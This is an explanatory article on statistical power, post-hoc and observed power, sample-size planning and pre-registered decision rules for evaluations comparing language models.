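# Statistical power before and after an evaluation, and why a frozen decision rule should stand

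## What are statistical power and a frozen decision rule?

Statistical power is the probability that a statistical test detects an effect of a stated size, if an effect of that size exists. Researchers in medicine, psychology and AI evaluation calculate it before they collect data, to find out how much data they need. Some also calculate it afterwards, usually when a test has found nothing, to argue that the study was too small. A decision rule is the full procedure for turning data into a conclusion, and it is frozen if researchers fix and record it before anyone has seen the results it will be applied to. A power calculation made after a disappointing result can look like a reason to change the rule.

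### Testing the gap between two models

Suppose evaluators want to know whether language model B answers questions more accurately than model A. They give both models the same 1,050 questions, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 percentage points. The observed gap is B's percentage of right answers minus A's. The true gap is the difference the models would show over an endless supply of similar questions. The observed gap will rarely equal the true gap, because a different set of 1,050 questions would have produced a different result. The standard error measures how much the observed gap varies from one set of questions to another. Here it is 1.07 percentage points, so if the evaluators repeated the test with many such sets, about two-thirds of the observed gaps would be within 1.07 points of the true gap.

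The null hypothesis is that the true gap is zero. The alternative hypothesis is that it is some other value, large or small, positive or negative.

Suppose B comes out 1.5 points ahead. The p-value is the probability of an observed gap at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. A gap of 1.5 points is 1.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. This does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 16% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this first among 25 common misreadings.

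Alpha is the cut-off for the p-value. The evaluators set it at 0.05 and will declare B better if B is ahead and the two-sided p-value is below 0.05. Since a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of 1.96 standard errors, B must lead by more than about 2.1 points (1.96 × 1.07). If the two models are equally good, the test will still be significant in 5% of such evaluations, half of them in B's favour. That 5% is the Type I error rate. Greenland and colleagues stress that alpha and the p-value differ, although both are probabilities on the same scale. Alpha is fixed by the design, while the p-value is unknown until the data are in.

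A p-value for a gap of zero doesn't show which other gaps fit the data. The evaluators can also test whether the true gap is 1 point, 3 points, or any other value. The values with a p-value above 0.05 form the 95% confidence interval. For an observed gap of 1.5 points, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.6, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with a lead of 3 points. If the procedure's assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals that researchers compute this way contain the true value, though any single interval either contains it or does not.

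### Error rates fixed in advance

This way of thinking about tests comes from Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They doubted that a test could reveal whether a particular hypothesis is true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep anyone who followed them from being wrong too often over a long run of decisions.

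Such a rule can lead its user to reject a true hypothesis (a Type I error) or accept a false one (a Type II error). Neyman and Pearson compared the choice between these risks to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict. In that problem, which error is worse depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. They left that balance to the investigator, since mathematics could only help to control the risks. Their method caps the risk of a Type I error at a chosen level, then picks the test within that cap that has the smallest risk of a Type II error. The second step requires naming an alternative, because the chance of missing an effect depends on what the effect is.

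One of their examples compares two tests of whether a population with a known mean has a stated standard deviation, using five measurements. Each test rejects a true hypothesis 1% of the time. If the real standard deviation is twice the stated value, the test that measures spread around the sample's own average misses the difference 49% of the time, and the test that uses the known mean misses it about 42% of the time. They wrote that the first test has less power.

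Power is one minus the Type II error rate. The usual targets are an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%. Lakens says in *Sample Size Justification* that the 80% target has no solid justification and that researchers should weigh the cost of collecting more data against the consequences of missing an effect.

### Power as a function of the true gap

For models A and B the calculation takes one line. B wins if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the observed gap scatters around the true gap in a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. So, to a close approximation,

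power = Φ(true gap ÷ 1.07 − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. (The formula leaves out the chance that the test comes out significant in A's favour when B is better, which is below 0.1% for every gap in the table.) For a true gap of 3 points, 3 ÷ 1.07 is 2.80, subtracting 1.96 leaves 0.84, and a standard normal variable falls below 0.84 about 80% of the time.

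| True gap (percentage points) | True gap in standard errors | Power | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 29% | 71% |
| 2.1 | 1.96 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.80 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 3.74 | 96% | 4% |

In the row for 2.1 points, the true gap equals the threshold, and the test detects it only half the time because the threshold applies to the observed gap, which lands below the true gap as often as above it. The true gap must be 3 points to have an 80% chance of detection. That is the design's minimum detectable effect, the true effect that a design of a given size detects with a stated power, usually 80%. The smallest effect of interest is the smallest true difference that would matter for the decision. Evaluators can't get it from a formula, and whether it is more or less than 3 points depends on what they plan to do with model B.

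The table doesn't depend on the evaluation's result. The evaluators could have written all four rows before either model answered a question, and the rows stay the same whether B ends up 5 points ahead or half a point behind. A different design would change them. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error and raise the power to detect a true gap of 1.5 points from 29% to 80%. Lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.01 would cut the power to detect a true gap of 3 points from 80% to 59%.

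It also follows that "the power of the study" is incomplete unless it specifies an effect size. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* points out that a trial usually has one null hypothesis and infinitely many alternatives, of which the designers pick one. The designers of CLEAR, a trial in advanced kidney cancer, picked a hazard ratio of 0.714, meaning that patients on the new treatment would get worse or die at 71.4% of the rate in the comparison group. The trial's estimate was 0.39. The stated power was for 0.714, and the better result did not change it. Lakens notes that the true effect is unknown, so nobody can plan to have enough power for it. Planners can only secure enough power for an effect worth detecting.

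Greenland and colleagues define power as a frequency over repetitions of one design, and they work out what this implies for two studies that each have 80% power. Suppose B is truly 3 points better than A, and two teams each compare them on their own draw of 1,050 questions, which gives each team 80% power. Both teams will find B better 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and exactly one team will 32% of the time. When only one team finds B better, the results differ because the teams drew different questions, not because one design had more power.

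### What a decision rule contains, and how researchers freeze it

People often speak of "p below 0.05" as if it were the rule. It is one line of it. The rule for models A and B needs at least these entries:

| Element | Comparison of A and B |
|---|---|
| Measure | Percentage of right answers, B minus A |
| Test | Two-sided test of the gap against zero, with differences taken question by question |
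| Threshold | p-value below 0.05 |
| Sample size | 1,050 questions, the same for both models |
| Stopping point | One analysis, after both models have answered every question |
| Meaning of each outcome | Significant with B ahead: B is better. Significant with A ahead: A is better. Anything else: the test has not shown a difference. |

Evaluators most easily leave the last entry vague, but some recent AI studies spell it out. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) allowed three verdicts, applied mechanically and in order: a pass; a "clean negative", if the experiment worked and the main predictions failed by more than a stated margin of noise; and, in every other case, a "cap", for which the researchers had to name the obstacle that prevented a verdict. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) had a rule covering eight parts of an experiment.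 The researchers agreed beforehand that if they completed only four, they would describe those four, call the hypothesis inconclusive, and not write a four-part version of the rule after seeing the numbers. A rule can also settle which of several analyses counts. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a paired comparison of a coding agent with and without reminders of its last finding, made the first run over 48 pairs primary and stated that analyses of a second run could not change the headline result.

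One reason to record all this before seeing the results is that the p-value depends on several assumptions, and Greenland and colleagues include among them that nobody used the results to decide which analysis to present. If the evaluators choose the measure or the threshold after looking, they can still calculate a p-value, but the 5% no longer describes how often they go wrong. A frozen rule lets a reader check, at least in part, whether that assumption holds.

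Researchers freeze a rule in several ways, which they often combine. They can register it by depositing the text with a public registry that dates it. They can save it as a commit, a dated snapshot in version-control software. They can also publish a hash of the file, a short string computed from its contents that in practice changes if anyone alters a single character.

These methods do not prove the same thing. A hash shows that a file has not changed but not when it was created, as *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) acknowledges about its own. Its assurance that nobody had read the test data before the final freeze rests on the researchers' own records. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the time of its freeze to the second, 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, and its analysis program halts if any pinned file differs from its recorded hash.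 However, that time is recorded only in a private repository, with no independent timestamp. Public commits are better evidence because outsiders can inspect the sequence. The appendix of *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) lists the time of each rule's commit beside the time of the first result that the rule governs. One rule preceded its first result by twelve minutes and another by one minute. An interval this short is not a fault in itself, since the code was ready and only the rule remained to be written, but it leaves the reader relying heavily on the accuracy of the recorded times.

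Freezing a decision rule does not strengthen a weak design. *What Does a Harness Repair?* calculated power before its third study, found it low for one of the possible verdicts, and accepted that without changing the sample sizes. Readers of the result can see that the researchers knew the risk when they took it.

### Which effect goes into the calculation

Two things distinguish one power calculation from another: when someone makes it, and which effect size goes in.

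The table above shows planned power. Evaluators choose an effect before they collect data, calculate the power to detect it, and use the result to set or judge the sample size. Before its final freeze, for example, the electricity study replayed older forecasts in 64-day windows and found that the typical minimum detectable effect for one hypothesis was 4.89%, about three times the 1.65% effect that its development data had suggested.

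A power calculation run after the results are in can still use an effect chosen independently of them. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends a version of this for existing data, called sensitivity analysis, which finds the smallest effect the study could reliably detect given the sample, alpha and a desired power. For A and B, that effect is 3 points, the same as before the evaluation. Hoenig and Heisey's *The Abuse of Power* accepts power calculations for planning, but rejects even this kind of figure as a guide to what a nonsignificant result means and recommends using the confidence interval instead.

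Observed power treats the observed effect as if it were the true one. With B 1.5 points ahead, the evaluators would use the first row of the table and report a power of 29%. This figure can be calculated from the p-value of 0.16, so it adds no information.

A fourth kind is calculated partway through the evaluation. Suppose the evaluators pause after 525 questions, with B 1.5 points ahead, and ask how likely the full run is to end in a significant result. If they assume the true gap is the 1.5 points seen so far, the chance is about 21%. If they assume it is the 3 points they planned for, the chance is about 58%. The data and the remaining questions are the same in both forecasts, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed gap.

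The terms "post hoc power" and "retrospective power" do not specify whether a calculation uses the observed effect. Berg, Christensen and Ried‐Larsen (2023), in *The corruption of power*, use both terms for power calculated on data that researchers have already collected. The University of Texas teaching page *COMMON MISTEAKS* defines retrospective power as power calculated from the data, and adds that only some ways of calculating it use the observed effect. In G*Power, a free program for power calculations, the "post hoc" option calculates power from alpha, the sample size and whatever effect the user enters. In a worked example, Kang (2021), in *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software*, enters the observed effect from two groups of 30 patients with average pain scores of 7 and 5, and gets a power of 85%. Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than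 Never Conditioning*, reports a "retrospective power" of 0.463 for a small early evaluation, but the label alone does not show which effect was used.

Post-hoc power is best used as the broad term for any power calculation made after the results, of which observed power is the most common kind. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) warns that objections to observed power do not necessarily apply to every calculation made after data collection. O’Keefe would drop all the labels, including "a priori power", and have researchers state and justify the values they used. For models A and B, they would write that the design had 80% power to detect a true gap of 3 points at a two-sided alpha of 0.05. Writing only that "the evaluation had 80% power" omits the gap and alpha, which a reader would need to check the claim.

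## How is the sample size of an AI evaluation planned?

The comparison of models A and B used 1,050 questions. That number follows from the smallest effect of interest, the variance of the measurements, alpha and the target power. Evaluators usually set alpha and power by convention. The other two are harder to set, because the smallest effect of interest depends on how the result will be used and the variance must be estimated from data.

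### From a target gap to a number of questions

Suppose B costs more to run than A, and buyers would pay the extra only for a gain of at least 3 percentage points. The smallest effect of interest is then 3 points. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises evaluators to write down, before they see any results, the smallest improvement that would justify deployment, so that they can't later define a win as whatever gap they observed.

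Models A and B answer the same questions, and each question is scored +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these scores is the observed gap. Questions scored +1 or −1 are discordant, and their share of all questions is the discordance rate. If the discordance rate is 12% and the true gap is 3 points in B's favor, B alone is right on 7.5% of questions and A alone on 4.5%.

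The variance of a difference is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The square is 1 for every discordant question and 0 for every other, so

variance = discordance rate − gap² = 0.12 − 0.03² = 0.1191.

Evaluators planning for small gaps can drop the second term because it is negligible. The standard error of the gap over n questions is then √(0.12 ÷ n), or 1.07 points for 1,050 questions.

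As before, power is 80% when the true gap equals 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Setting 0.03 equal to 2.80 × √(0.12 ÷ n) and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × discordance rate ÷ gap² = 7.85 × 0.12 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,050.

The required number of questions is proportional to the discordance rate and inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a target of 1.5 points would need about 4,200. For 90% power at the original gap, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the number rises to about 1,400. Evaluators who lower alpha to account for multiple comparisons need still more questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates that dividing alpha by 40, to cover 40 comparisons, multiplies the required sample by about 2.11.

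Often the benchmark already exists and nobody can add to it. The same equation then gives the minimum detectable effect:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(discordance rate ÷ n).

At a discordance rate of 12%, this is 5.6 points for 300 questions, 4.3 points for 500 and 3.0 points for 1,050. If the figure is larger than the smallest effect of interest, the benchmark will often miss gaps that matter. (Evaluators who want to show that two models are about equally good need an equivalence test, which has its own sample-size calculation.)

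### What pairing saves

If A and B answered different questions, the random choice of questions would affect their scores independently. Suppose A is right on 70% of questions and B on 73%. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is p(1 − p), which is 0.210 for A and 0.197 for B, and these add up to 0.407. Using 0.407 in the formula instead of 0.12 gives about 3,550 questions for each model, or 7,100 answers in all, compared with 2,100 for the paired design.

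Pairing helps because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. The general formula subtracts that overlap:

variance = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same question. In this example a discordance rate of 12% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.71. With a ρ of zero, pairing saves nothing.

The reduction in sample size from pairing varies widely in practice. Kotawala used published question-by-question scores for five small open models on four benchmarks to calculate the sample size needed for each of the 40 possible comparisons. Pairing reduced the required sample by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39.

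A planner who has only a calculator for separate samples may try to convert its result to a paired sample size by multiplying by (1 − ρ). This works only if the result accounts for the variance of both models' scores. Kotawala's example compares accuracies of 65% and 60% with a ρ of 0.30, for which the correct paired sample is 1,028 questions. If the calculator returns 1,471 per model, the multiplication gives 1,030, which is correct to within rounding. If it returns 736, which accounts for only one model's variance, the multiplication gives 515, half the required number. With 515 questions, the power is about 51%, although the planner believes it is 80%.

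Kotawala attributes the 736 to the textbook formula in Jacob Cohen's *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, to G*Power and to the R package pwr. That attribution is worth checking before repeating it. Two separate question sets would need about 1,470 questions each, so a program that gave 736 as the size per model would be wrong for the unpaired problem as well. Readers can test their own software by entering 65% and 60% and seeing which number it returns. Planning directly from the discordance rate avoids the conversion.

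### Repeated runs

A language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Jarmak built a tool that turns merged code changes into test tasks. In one run on a family of five tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054, with an advantage of 0.300 on a single task. After three runs per configuration, the lead was 0.0035 and the advantage on that task was zero. Jarmak averaged the three runs for each task before the statistical test, which left five paired observations rather than fifteen.

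Evaluators can treat the variance of the difference as a sum of two parts. One part reflects real variation between questions in how much better B is, and the other reflects inconsistency within a question. Running each question K times divides only the second part by K. Suppose that the 0.12 for A and B splits evenly:

| Runs per question | Variance (0.06 + 0.06 ÷ runs) | Questions needed | Answers per model |
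|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 785 | 1,570 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 630 | 3,140 |
| Unlimited | 0.060 | 520 | Unlimited |

Repeating questions is therefore an inefficient substitute for adding new ones, and no amount of repetition brings the required number of questions below 520. Repetition makes sense when new questions are scarce and extra answers are easy to generate. Jarmak reports that in a worked example by Miller (2024), extra answers per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

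The split also depends on what the evaluators want to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. For a claim about the fixed set, the only noise comes from models answering the same question differently across runs, and more runs can reduce it as far as the budget allows. For the broader claim, the choice of questions also adds noise. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes two tasks, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered each table question more consistently, so repeated runs would help more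 on the fallacies.

### Clustered questions

The formula assumes that each question brings independent information. Benchmark authors often write many questions from one template or draw them from a few subjects, and a model that is better at one is then likely to be better at its neighbours. The usual correction is the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the average cluster size and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the differences within a cluster are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through clusters of 10 with an ICC of 0.1, which give a design effect of 1.9. If the 1,050 questions for A and B had this structure, they would be worth about 550 independent ones. The power to detect 3 points would fall from 80% to about 53%, and restoring it would take about 2,000 questions.

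Large clusters raise the required sample size even when the ICC is small. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, as clusters of about 859 questions each. Across nine comparisons, the median ICC was 0.001, yet the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair of models, the required sample rose from 432 questions to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Between five and nine of the comparisons lacked the target power, depending on whether Kotawala grouped questions by subject, half-subject or difficulty.

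*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) asks researchers to define the unit of analysis in advance so that they don't count dependent observations as independent. Kaur applies the same idea to red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, each in response to the model's previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial must start again with no shared state.

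### Automated judges

Many evaluations use a language model to grade the answers, and its mistakes increase the required sample size. Suppose a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, at random and equally for A and B. These errors shrink the measured gap to 80% of its true size, from 3 points to 2.4. They also create disagreements where none existed, which raises the discordance rate from 12% to about 26%. The required sample rises from 1,050 questions to about 3,500.

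A judge that favours one model is a worse problem, because a larger sample makes a false result more likely. Suppose A and B are equally good but the judge gives B a 1-point advantage, perhaps because B writes longer answers. The test will wrongly show B to be better about 15% of the time with 1,050 questions and about 82% of the time with 10,000.

High agreement with human graders doesn't rule this out. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), the risk of a false positive peaked, for many agreement measures, when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a subset of answers that humans have also graded, then corrects the result. The plan then needs one sample size for the judge and another for the humans.

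Even with unlimited judge scores, the correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's differences and the humans'. If the squared correlation is 0.4, Arawjo's threshold for a worthwhile judge, a comparison that would otherwise need 1,050 human-graded questions still needs about 630. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items or 15 human labels, a cut-off Arawjo describes as only loosely informed by the simulations.

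### Rare failures

Safety evaluations often look for behaviour that occurs in one answer out of a hundred or fewer, and such rates leave little to count. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculated the power of several public test suites to detect a new model that halves a harm rate of 1%:

| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
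| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

At an alpha of 0.05, an 80% chance of detection would require 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

These figures describe the sample sizes under assumed conditions and do not rank the suites. Kaur assumed the 1% rate for all of them, including XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts measure needless refusals, and SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions. At an assumed rate of 8%, four of the eight suites had enough power. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, so it overstates power if the prompts come from templates.

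The figure of 3,679 may be larger than necessary, because it matches the formula for separate samples and two models can easily receive the same prompts. If the safer model failed only on prompts where the other also failed, a paired one-sided test would need roughly 1,230 prompts. The models' results would differ on only about six of those, too few for the normal approximation to be precise. If the two models failed on unrelated prompts, pairing would not reduce the sample size.

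Bounding one model's failure rate takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% limit of about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%. Planners can use the same formula to choose n. To have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures, they need 299 prompts if the model fails 1% of the time and 2,995 if it fails 0.1% of the time.

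### Planning by simulation

No simple formula covers an evaluation with clustered questions, several runs, a fallible judge and five hypotheses at once. Evaluators can instead write a program that generates artificial results with a chosen true gap and realistic noise, apply the planned analysis to them, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The share of repetitions in which the result meets the rule for declaring an effect estimates the power. Running the program again with a gap of zero estimates the Type I error rate, which evaluators can compare with the planned alpha. At 80% power, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points with 200 repetitions and about 1.3 with 1,000.

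A power simulation has to use the same analysis that the evaluators will run. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that language models recommend, first simulated tests that pooled eight prompts and three models. With three runs, such a test has 72 observations, and its power looks high. But the audit compared single cells, each with one model and one prompt. With five runs per condition, power in those cells was only 0.15 to 0.23, even for a large effect.

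*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is a protocol for a study that has not yet reported results. It starts from 240 items, which three models would answer under three length limits and 22 language combinations, for 47,520 runs. Zhu and Wang will simulate the complete design before the freeze to set the final number of items. A formula for a single comparison would not fit because the items recur across conditions and five hypotheses share one correction for multiple testing.

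AI 800-3 proposes generalized linear mixed models, which separate variation between questions from variation within them. A simulation for planning sample size needs estimates of both, but the abstract by Keller and colleagues and NIST's summary describe the models as a way to analyse results. These two texts mention simulated data for comparing estimation methods, and neither mentions power or the choice of a sample size.

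### What a pilot can and cannot supply

Evaluators often run a small pilot to get the missing inputs. If they first give A and B 50 questions, the standard error of the gap is 4.9 points, so a true gap of 3 points could appear as −6 or +12. A pilot this small provides almost no information about the effect.

The variance is easier to estimate, but the estimate is still rough. If the true discordance rate is 12%, about 97% of such pilots will contain between 2 and 11 discordant questions, giving estimated rates from 4% to 22%. The evaluators would then plan for between 350 and 1,920 questions. With 350 questions, the real power would be about 37%. Jarmak repeats the recommendation of Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) to use at least 20 pilot runs for estimating variance between runs, and treats this as a minimum.

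Using the pilot's effect size does more harm, especially if the evaluators go ahead only when the pilot is significant, because small pilots reach significance mainly when they overstate the effect. Almudevar and Almudevar (2026), in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, calculated the real risk of missing the effect in a follow-up study planned for a 10% risk. The real risk is about 30% if the true effect equals 1.96 standard errors of the pilot, and about 70% if it equals one standard error, as it would in a pilot of about 130 questions for A and B.

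Almudevar and Almudevar argue that power was overstated on a large scale in the Open Science Collaboration's replication of psychology experiments, which based its sample sizes on the originally published effects. The project reported an average power of 92%, but they estimate about 53%, although they had to treat many kinds of test as if they were one. They propose that researchers either plan for a lower risk of missing a real effect than they want, which compensates for the overstatement, or choose the effect by its cost or benefit instead of estimating it.

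For A and B, the 3 points already come from the decision, so only the discordance rate is uncertain. The evaluators can calculate the sample for several plausible values:

| Target gap | 8% discordance | 12% discordance | 20% discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,570 | 2,350 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 700 | 1,050 | 1,740 |
| 4 points | 390 | 590 | 980 |

A cautious planner would choose 1,740 questions to detect a gap of 3 points. A planner with less money might choose 1,050 and state that the power falls to about 58% if the discordance rate turns out to be 20%.

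### When the affordable sample is too small

Suppose the evaluators can pay for only 500 questions. At a discordance rate of 12%, their power to detect a 3-point difference is about 49%. Until they freeze the decision rule, they can change any part of the design.

Adding questions is the simplest way to raise power, and dropping a third model or a secondary comparison may free up the money. A less noisy measure can also help. If half the variance comes from inconsistent answers, running each question five times would raise power to about 70% with the same 500 questions. A more accurate judge would also reduce noise.

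They can also plan for a larger gap. With 500 questions, the test has 80% power to detect a gap of 4.3 points, which is a reasonable target if the buyers would ignore anything smaller. If a 3-point gain would still change their decision, the new target only hides the problem, because the test will miss such a gain as often as before.

Evaluators can also change the balance between false positives and missed effects, which is called compromise power analysis. They fix the sample size and the effect size, choose a ratio between the two risks based on how serious each error is, and solve for the threshold that produces that ratio. The conventional 5% risk of a false positive and 20% risk of a missed effect imply a ratio of one to four. With 500 questions, keeping that ratio gives an alpha of about 10% and a power of about 61%. If both errors are equally serious, a threshold of 1.2 standard errors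 gives a 23% risk of each. Almudevar and Almudevar argue on scientific and ethical grounds for balancing the two rates instead of concentrating on false positives, but an alpha of 23% will persuade few readers unless the evaluators justify treating the errors as equally serious.

Evaluators may decide to run the test with 49% power and say so, as *What Does a Harness Repair?* did for one of its verdicts. This can be worthwhile if later studies will add to the data. A less obvious drawback, which Jarmak points out, is that significant results from low-powered tests tend to exaggerate the effect. With 500 questions, B needs an observed lead of just over 3.0 points to win. If its true lead is 3 points, every win will overstate it, and the average winning estimate will be about 4.3 points.

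The remaining choice is not to run the study. Kaur recommends this for the rarest harms and advises developers to rely on other kinds of evidence, because even 100,000 prompts without a failure could not halve the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.001% rather than 0.0005%.

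## What does power calculated after the results tell you?

Suppose the evaluators run the comparison as planned and B finishes 1.5 percentage points ahead of A. As calculated earlier, the p-value is 0.16 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 3.6 points, so the test has not shown a difference.

A colleague then asks how much power the evaluation had, and reports the observed power of 29%.

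Observed power adds nothing to the p-value, so the 29% can't show that the evaluation was too weak to find a difference that may well exist. For the same reason, a figure of 90% would not have supported an argument from the colleague that a strong test had found nothing because there was nothing to find.

### Observed power restates the p-value

Let z be the observed gap divided by its standard error, ignoring its sign. The p-value depends on z alone:

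p = 2 × (1 − Φ(z)).

Each p-value corresponds to exactly one z. Once the evaluators have set alpha at 0.05, observed power also depends on z alone:

observed power = Φ(z − 1.96).

Anyone who knows the p-value can therefore calculate z, and then the observed power, without seeing either model's answers.

| p-value | z | Observed power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 10% |
| 0.16 | 1.40 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 50% |
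| 0.01 | 2.58 | 73% |
| 0.005 | 2.81 | 80% |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 91% |

At a p-value of 0.05, z equals 1.96. Subtracting the critical value of 1.96 leaves zero, so observed power is 50%, the same as for a true gap exactly on the threshold.

Hoenig and Heisey derive this relationship for a one-sided test and extend it to others. They also correct a common claim that observed power must be below 50% whenever a result is not significant. In a two-sided test, the chance of a significant result in the opposite direction adds about 0.004 percentage points to observed power at the threshold, and test statistics with skewed distributions can produce an observed power far above 50% there. For the tests in this comparison, though, the relationship rules out the colleague's argument for "nothing to find", because an observed power of 80% requires a z of about 2.80, which is significant.

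The 29% is also a poor estimate of the evaluation's real power, which depends on the unknown true gap. B would have had less than a 1% chance of a significant win if the true gap were at the bottom of the confidence interval, and a 92% chance if it were at the top.

High observed power can mislead too. Rafi (2019), in *Misplaced Confidence in Observed Power*, criticises a trial of the antidepressant escitalopram in heart patients. The trial found fewer major cardiac events on the drug, with a hazard ratio of 0.69 and a p-value of 0.03. Its investigators then calculated a power of 89.7% from these results and used it to judge their reliability. Rafi objects that nobody can know whether 0.69 is the true ratio. The 89.7% is also odd, because a p-value of 0.03 corresponds to an observed power of about 58% by the formula above. The investigators must have used a different method or different inputs.

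Researchers still calculate observed power partly because it is easy. Giner-Sorolla, Montoya and colleagues (2024) note in *Power to Detect What?* that the statistics package SPSS offers it for many analyses. They add that journal reviewers sometimes ask for it, especially when a result is not significant, which gives authors a reason to report it even if they know better.

### The power approach paradox

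Power calculated after the results is redundant, and it does harm only because people draw conclusions from it. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations for interpreting finished experiments, and two of the journals asked for them as policy. Advocates argue that a nonsignificant result supports the null hypothesis more strongly if power was high, because a powerful test would probably have found a real effect.

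Suppose that the evaluation of A and B had ended in one of three ways, all short of significance:

| Observed gap (points) | p-value | Observed power | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 5% | −1.8 to 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 29% | −0.6 to 3.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.06 | 46% | −0.1 to 4.1 |

The gap of 2.0 points comes closest to showing that the models differ, yet by the power argument it is the best evidence that they are equal, because its observed power is highest. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox. Observed power and the evidence against the null hypothesis both rise with z, so ranking nonsignificant results by the power argument always puts the evidence for the null in reverse order.

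They attribute the mistake to researchers' training rather than carelessness. In work on environmental damage or product safety, missing a harmful effect is often the more serious error, and researchers wanted to guard against it. But they had learned to test only the hypothesis of no effect, so they added a power calculation to that test, which was the wrong one for their purpose.

### Why a detectable effect is not an upper limit

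Some researchers calculate how large the true effect would have to be for the study to have a high chance of detecting it, instead of using the observed effect. If the study finds no significant effect, they treat that size as an upper limit on the true effect. Hoenig and Heisey also reject this approach, using a short arithmetic example.

In a one-sided test with alpha at 0.05, the observed mean is 1.4 and the standard error is 1. The p-value is 0.08, so the result is not significant. The threshold for significance is 1.645, and the test would have 95% power if the true mean were 1.645 above that, at 3.29. Under the power argument, 3.29 is the upper limit on the true mean. The ordinary 95% upper confidence bound is 1.4 + 1.645, or 3.04.

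The detectable effect of 3.29 is close to the confidence bound of 3.04, but only the bound depends on the result. If the observed mean had been −1, the bound would have fallen to about 0.6 while the detectable effect stayed at 3.29. At 95% power, using the detectable effect as an upper limit is at least conservative, because a nonsignificant mean is always below 1.645 and its bound is therefore always below 3.29. But at the conventional 80% power, the detectable effect is about 2.49, and a researcher who used it as a limit would dismiss values between 2.49 and 3.04 that fit the data. The same happens with A and B, whose minimum detectable effect is 3.0 points and whose interval extends to 3.6.

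A test can have very high power at a value that its data don't refute. In another of Hoenig and Heisey's examples, a two-sided test yields a mean of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255, just short of significance. The confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so a true mean of 4 is compatible with the data, although the test's power at that value is 0.974. If the true mean were 4, the test would almost certainly have detected it, but the nonsignificant result doesn't make 4 nearly impossible, because the observed mean is only 1.95 standard errors below it.

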